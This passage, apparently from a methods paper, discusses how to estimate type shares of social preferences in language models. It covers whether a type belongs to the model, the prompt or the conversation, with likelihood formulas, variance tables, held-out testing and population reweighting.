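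Mei and co-authors also found evidence against treating a model's answers as draws from the human population. The models' answers varied far less than people's and usually had only one peak, while human answers had several distinct peaks, which suggests several groups of people.

A single peak in the amounts given is consistent with one representative agent, or with several types. If two equally common types give normally distributed amounts with the same standard deviation, two peaks appear only when the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Types that give 20 and 40 out of 100 on average, each with a standard deviation of 12, would produce one broad peak. Newer models differ a lot in how much their answers vary, as the *CogGym* comparison of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus showed.

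Some tests of whether a model is "human-like" favour a representative agent by design. Mei and co-authors calculated how probable a model's answers were under the distribution of human answers, and found that the average model answer was more probable than the average human one. Liang points out that a model would get the best possible score by always giving the most common human answer. Suppose 50 percent of people give half the money, 30 percent give nothing and 20 percent give a quarter. Human answers then have an average probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while a model that always gives half scores 0.5. The model would be rated more human-like than people are, even though it never keeps all the money, as 30 percent of them do.

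### The case for each unit

Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives only one sampled answer, which is a good reason to care about single draws. If a model's preference ordering changes from answer to answer, an average can look stable while individual users get very different treatment. Someone who delegates a single decision mainly needs to know how likely the model is to choose selfishly.

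But that probability depends on the menu as well as on the model. An efficiency-seeker with α = β = 0.5 and a choice precision of 0.01 makes the selfish choice, (600, 200), in 27 percent of draws when the alternative is (500, 500) and in 55 percent when it is (380, 380).

A single conversation can contain enough choices to assign a type. For example, an agent that manages a budget might make dozens of decisions in one conversation. But the apparent type may come from a single random draw at the start.

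Prompts are a more defensible unit, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning rather than social preferences, treats each distinct prompt as one unit for this reason. Its main comparisons use 50 generated texts for each of 8 questions, so there are 400 texts but only 8 units.

The objection to treating prompts as subjects is that rewording a prompt without changing the payoffs should not change a preference about payoffs. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, had GPT-4.1 play strategic games, including repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one test without personas, replacing one sentence of the instructions and changing its position raised cooperation from 0 out of 40 to 37 out of 40. A mixture model with prompts as subjects would almost certainly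 assign the two wordings to different types, but one could equally conclude that GPT-4.1 has no stable preference in this game.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, treats such reversals as failures of measurement. In one of Lin's examples, an experiment on moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Lin is clearly right about labels, since they contain no information about the outcomes. But a reversal need not be a measurement failure when the description changes who receives the money, as in Cook and colleagues' foreign-exchange game, because a preference can reasonably depend on the recipient.

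Milička (2024) gives the best argument for classifying personas rather than models in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*. Milička separates the model from the characters it simulates and argues that only the characters can have anything like goals. On this view, "the model is selfish" means that somebody found a prompt under which it simulates a selfish character. If the prompt specifies no persona, the model still simulates a default character, usually a helpful assistant.

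With personas, however, the researcher often supplies the types. In Nakajima's main experiment, GPT-4.1 played as sixteen personas, one for each combination of two age groups and three pairs of traits: agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking. Nakajima labelled a persona cooperative if it had at least two of the traits agreeable, patient and risk-averse, as eight of the sixteen did by design. In the repeated games, these eight cooperated in the first round 51 to 72 percentage points more often than the others, depending on the condition. A mixture model with two types would probably give shares near one half, but only because the design has equal numbers of each kind of persona.

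Treating the whole model as the subject avoids this problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also gives a practical reason to do so. People who delegate decisions can't state their preferences for every situation in advance, so the model's default preferences fill the gaps. If many people in the same market delegate to the same model, those defaults can affect how the market allocates resources.

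As early as 2024, *LLM economicus?* estimated preferences model by model, fitting Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to each model's choices in 56 versions of the ultimatum game. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, so its estimated aversion to being behind was too large to plot. A model's default preferences can also change with the prompt, and developers can update a model without announcing it. A share of models counts each model once, however many decisions it makes.

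### How far repeated draws generalise

Suppose a researcher sends one prompt to a model 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, and gets 300 selfish choices. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 33 percent, which is correct for further draws from the same model with the same prompt and settings. Lin calls such draws conditionally independent, meaning that once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, one draw provides no further information about another. They are not independent in the way that answers from 1,000 different people are, and Lin lists analysing 1,000 draws as 1,000 participants among the main threats to this kind of research.

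Milička writes that repeating a prompt does not produce independent trials, even at a high temperature. The disagreement is mostly about words. The draws are independent as samples of responses to that prompt, but strongly correlated as samples of responses to prompts in general, because they all share that prompt's peculiarities.

The size of the problem depends on how much prompts differ. With J wordings and R draws from each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

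V_between / J + V_within / (J × R)

where V_between is the variance of the selfish rate across wordings and V_within is the average variance of the draws from one wording. Suppose the selfish rate averages 30 percent and has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across wordings. Then V_between is 0.04 and V_within is 0.17. The table shows three ways to spend the same 1,000 draws.

| Wordings | Draws per wording | Standard error for the average wording |
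|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |

A million draws from one wording would leave the standard error at 20 points. One draw from each of 1,000 wordings would lower it to 1.4 points, but the researcher could no longer distinguish differences between wordings from noise.

In Nakajima's data, repeated runs of the same persona added little information. Each persona played six games per condition, for a total of 96. By one estimate, 85 to 96 percent of the variance in first-round cooperation was between personas, so the 96 games carried about as much information as 16 to 18 independent ones. That estimate may be too high, because with only six games a persona can look perfectly consistent by chance. Other assumptions put the share as low as 47 percent, but even then the 96 games would be equivalent to only about 29 independent ones.

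In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends choosing the unit based on the comparison a study makes. The unit is the model when a study compares several models, and the prompt when it examines how wording affects one model. Lin would treat results from fewer than five models as describing only those models, and would want about 20 models before trusting an estimate of how much models vary. These thresholds are rough guides, because they come from research on groups of people and Lin applies them to language models by analogy. A researcher with only a few models can still generalise across menus by randomly sampling many menus from a defined range of payoffs.

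### Attaching the type to a model, a prompt or a conversation

The mixture model itself can express these different choices of subject. In the standard version, which *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) uses for human players, each person's likelihood is a weighted average over the types. With language models, the data have more layers. Let f_k(m, p, c, t) be the probability that type k would make choice t in conversation c, under prompt or persona p, on model m. With Π for a product and Σ for a sum, the likelihood is one of the following:

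Type belongs to the model: L = Π_m [ Σ_k π_k Π_p Π_c Π_t f_k(m, p, c, t) ]

Type belongs to the prompt or persona: L = Π_m Π_p [ Σ_k π_k Π_c Π_t f_k(m, p, c, t) ]

Type belongs to the conversation: L = Π_m Π_p Π_c [ Σ_k π_k Π_t f_k(m, p, c, t) ]

The three versions differ only in the position of the sum over types. Everything inside the square brackets must come from a single type, so the type stays fixed across prompts in the first version, across conversations under one prompt in the second, and only within a conversation in the third. Moving the sum inside the last product means the type is drawn again for every answer, as Chawla and colleagues assume.

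Suppose ten models each hold ten conversations under each of ten prompts, and 30 percent of the 1,000 conversations are selfish. All three versions could report a selfish share of 30 percent, but that figure would mean something different in each.

| Type belongs to | Meaning of the 30 percent | Subjects | Standard error if they are independent | How a user could avoid selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
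| Model | three models are always selfish | 10 | 14.5 points | switch models |
| Prompt | 30 of the 100 pairs of model and prompt are always selfish | 100 | 4.6 points | change the prompt |
| Conversation | any conversation has a 30 percent chance of being selfish | 1,000 | 1.4 points | start a new conversation |

The 100 pairs may not be independent. If the same three prompts make every model selfish, the type is a property of the wording, and there are only ten wordings. To allow for this, the likelihood would need to include a type for each wording, shared by all the models.

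The choices can favour one version over another, as a small example shows. Suppose a selfish type keeps the money with probability 0.9, a generous type keeps it with probability 0.1, and the two types are equally common. A model has two conversations under one prompt. It keeps the money in both choices of the first conversation and gives it away in both choices of the second.

If the type belongs to the prompt, all four choices come from one type, and the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081. If it belongs to the conversation, each conversation has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, and the likelihood of both is 0.41² = 0.168. If every answer has its own type, each choice has a probability of one half, and the likelihood is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The conversation version fits best. If the model had kept the money all four times, the prompt version would have fitted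 best, with a likelihood of 0.328, while the other two likelihoods would have stayed the same.

Some designs cannot separate all the versions. If each menu is shown in a new conversation, each conversation contains only one choice, so assigning a type to each conversation is the same as assigning a type to each answer.

### Testing the versions on held-out choices

The versions predict new data differently, so a researcher can fit each one to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. The important decision is which data to withhold.

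Withholding whole conversations tests whether the type belongs to the prompt or the conversation. Suppose the selfish share is 30 percent and nine conversations under one prompt have been clearly selfish. For a tenth conversation, the conversation version can use only the overall shares, so it predicts that the model will keep the money with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The prompt version treats the prompt as selfish, based on the first nine conversations, and predicts 0.9. If the model usually keeps the money in such conversations, the prompt version will predict much better. Withholding whole prompts tests the model version against the prompt version in the same way. Withholding whole models tests only whether the types and shares carry over, because under every version the fitted data contain no specific information about a withheld model.

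Splitting the answers at random would be a mistake, because draws from the same prompt and menu would end up in both the fitting and test data, and a mixture model could predict well by reproducing how often the agent chose each option. Abels and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the repetitions of a scenario together. For their preference tests, they withheld one test at a time, and in a stricter version they also removed any menus with the same payoffs from the fitting data. Chawla and colleagues withheld pairs of options but not wordings, so their improved predictions don't show whether the orderings belong to answers or to prompts.

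Even if the prompt version clearly predicted best, that would not prove that prompts fall into types, because knowing the prompt would also improve predictions if prompts changed β gradually. The researcher should therefore compare the mixture with a model in which α and β vary smoothly from prompt to prompt, and accept types only if the mixture predicts better.

### Which prompts, and how often each one occurs

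A share of prompts or personas depends on how the researcher collected them. Suppose cooperative personas cooperate 75 percent of the time and the others 15 percent, roughly in line with the gaps Nakajima found. A set of sixteen personas would then average 45 percent if eight were cooperative, 60 percent if twelve were, and 30 percent if four were. Nakajima's preregistered check required an average between 36 and 63 percent, so the first two sets would pass and the last would fail, even though no persona changed its behaviour.

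Human samples seem to have the same problem, since rates of inequity aversion differ between students and the general population. But a survey researcher can at least compare a sample with a census, while no comparable count exists for prompts, and people can always write new ones.

The solution is to name the population before calculating the share. If w_p is the fraction of decisions in that population that come with prompt p, and τ_k(p) is the posterior probability that the model acts as type k under that prompt, the share is

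share of type k = sum over p of w_p × τ_k(p)

Suppose a model is selfish towards companies and generous towards friends. A researcher who tests 20 prompts, six of them about companies, would report a selfish share of 30 percent. The share would be 90 percent for a shopping assistant that deals with companies in 90 percent of its decisions, and 5 percent for an app that splits bills between friends and deals with companies 5 percent of the time. The posterior probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the shares differ only because the weights do.

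For people deciding whether to use an agent, the most useful population is usually the prompts it will receive in deployment. The weights then have to come from records of real use, and Milička noted in 2024 that few researchers had access to them. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of prompts that the researcher never tested. A usable report of a type share would therefore include the model version, the settings, the source of the prompts and the period they cover. For example, a researcher might report that a particular model acted selfishly under 30 percent of prompts drawn at random from one month of a shopping assistant's traffic.
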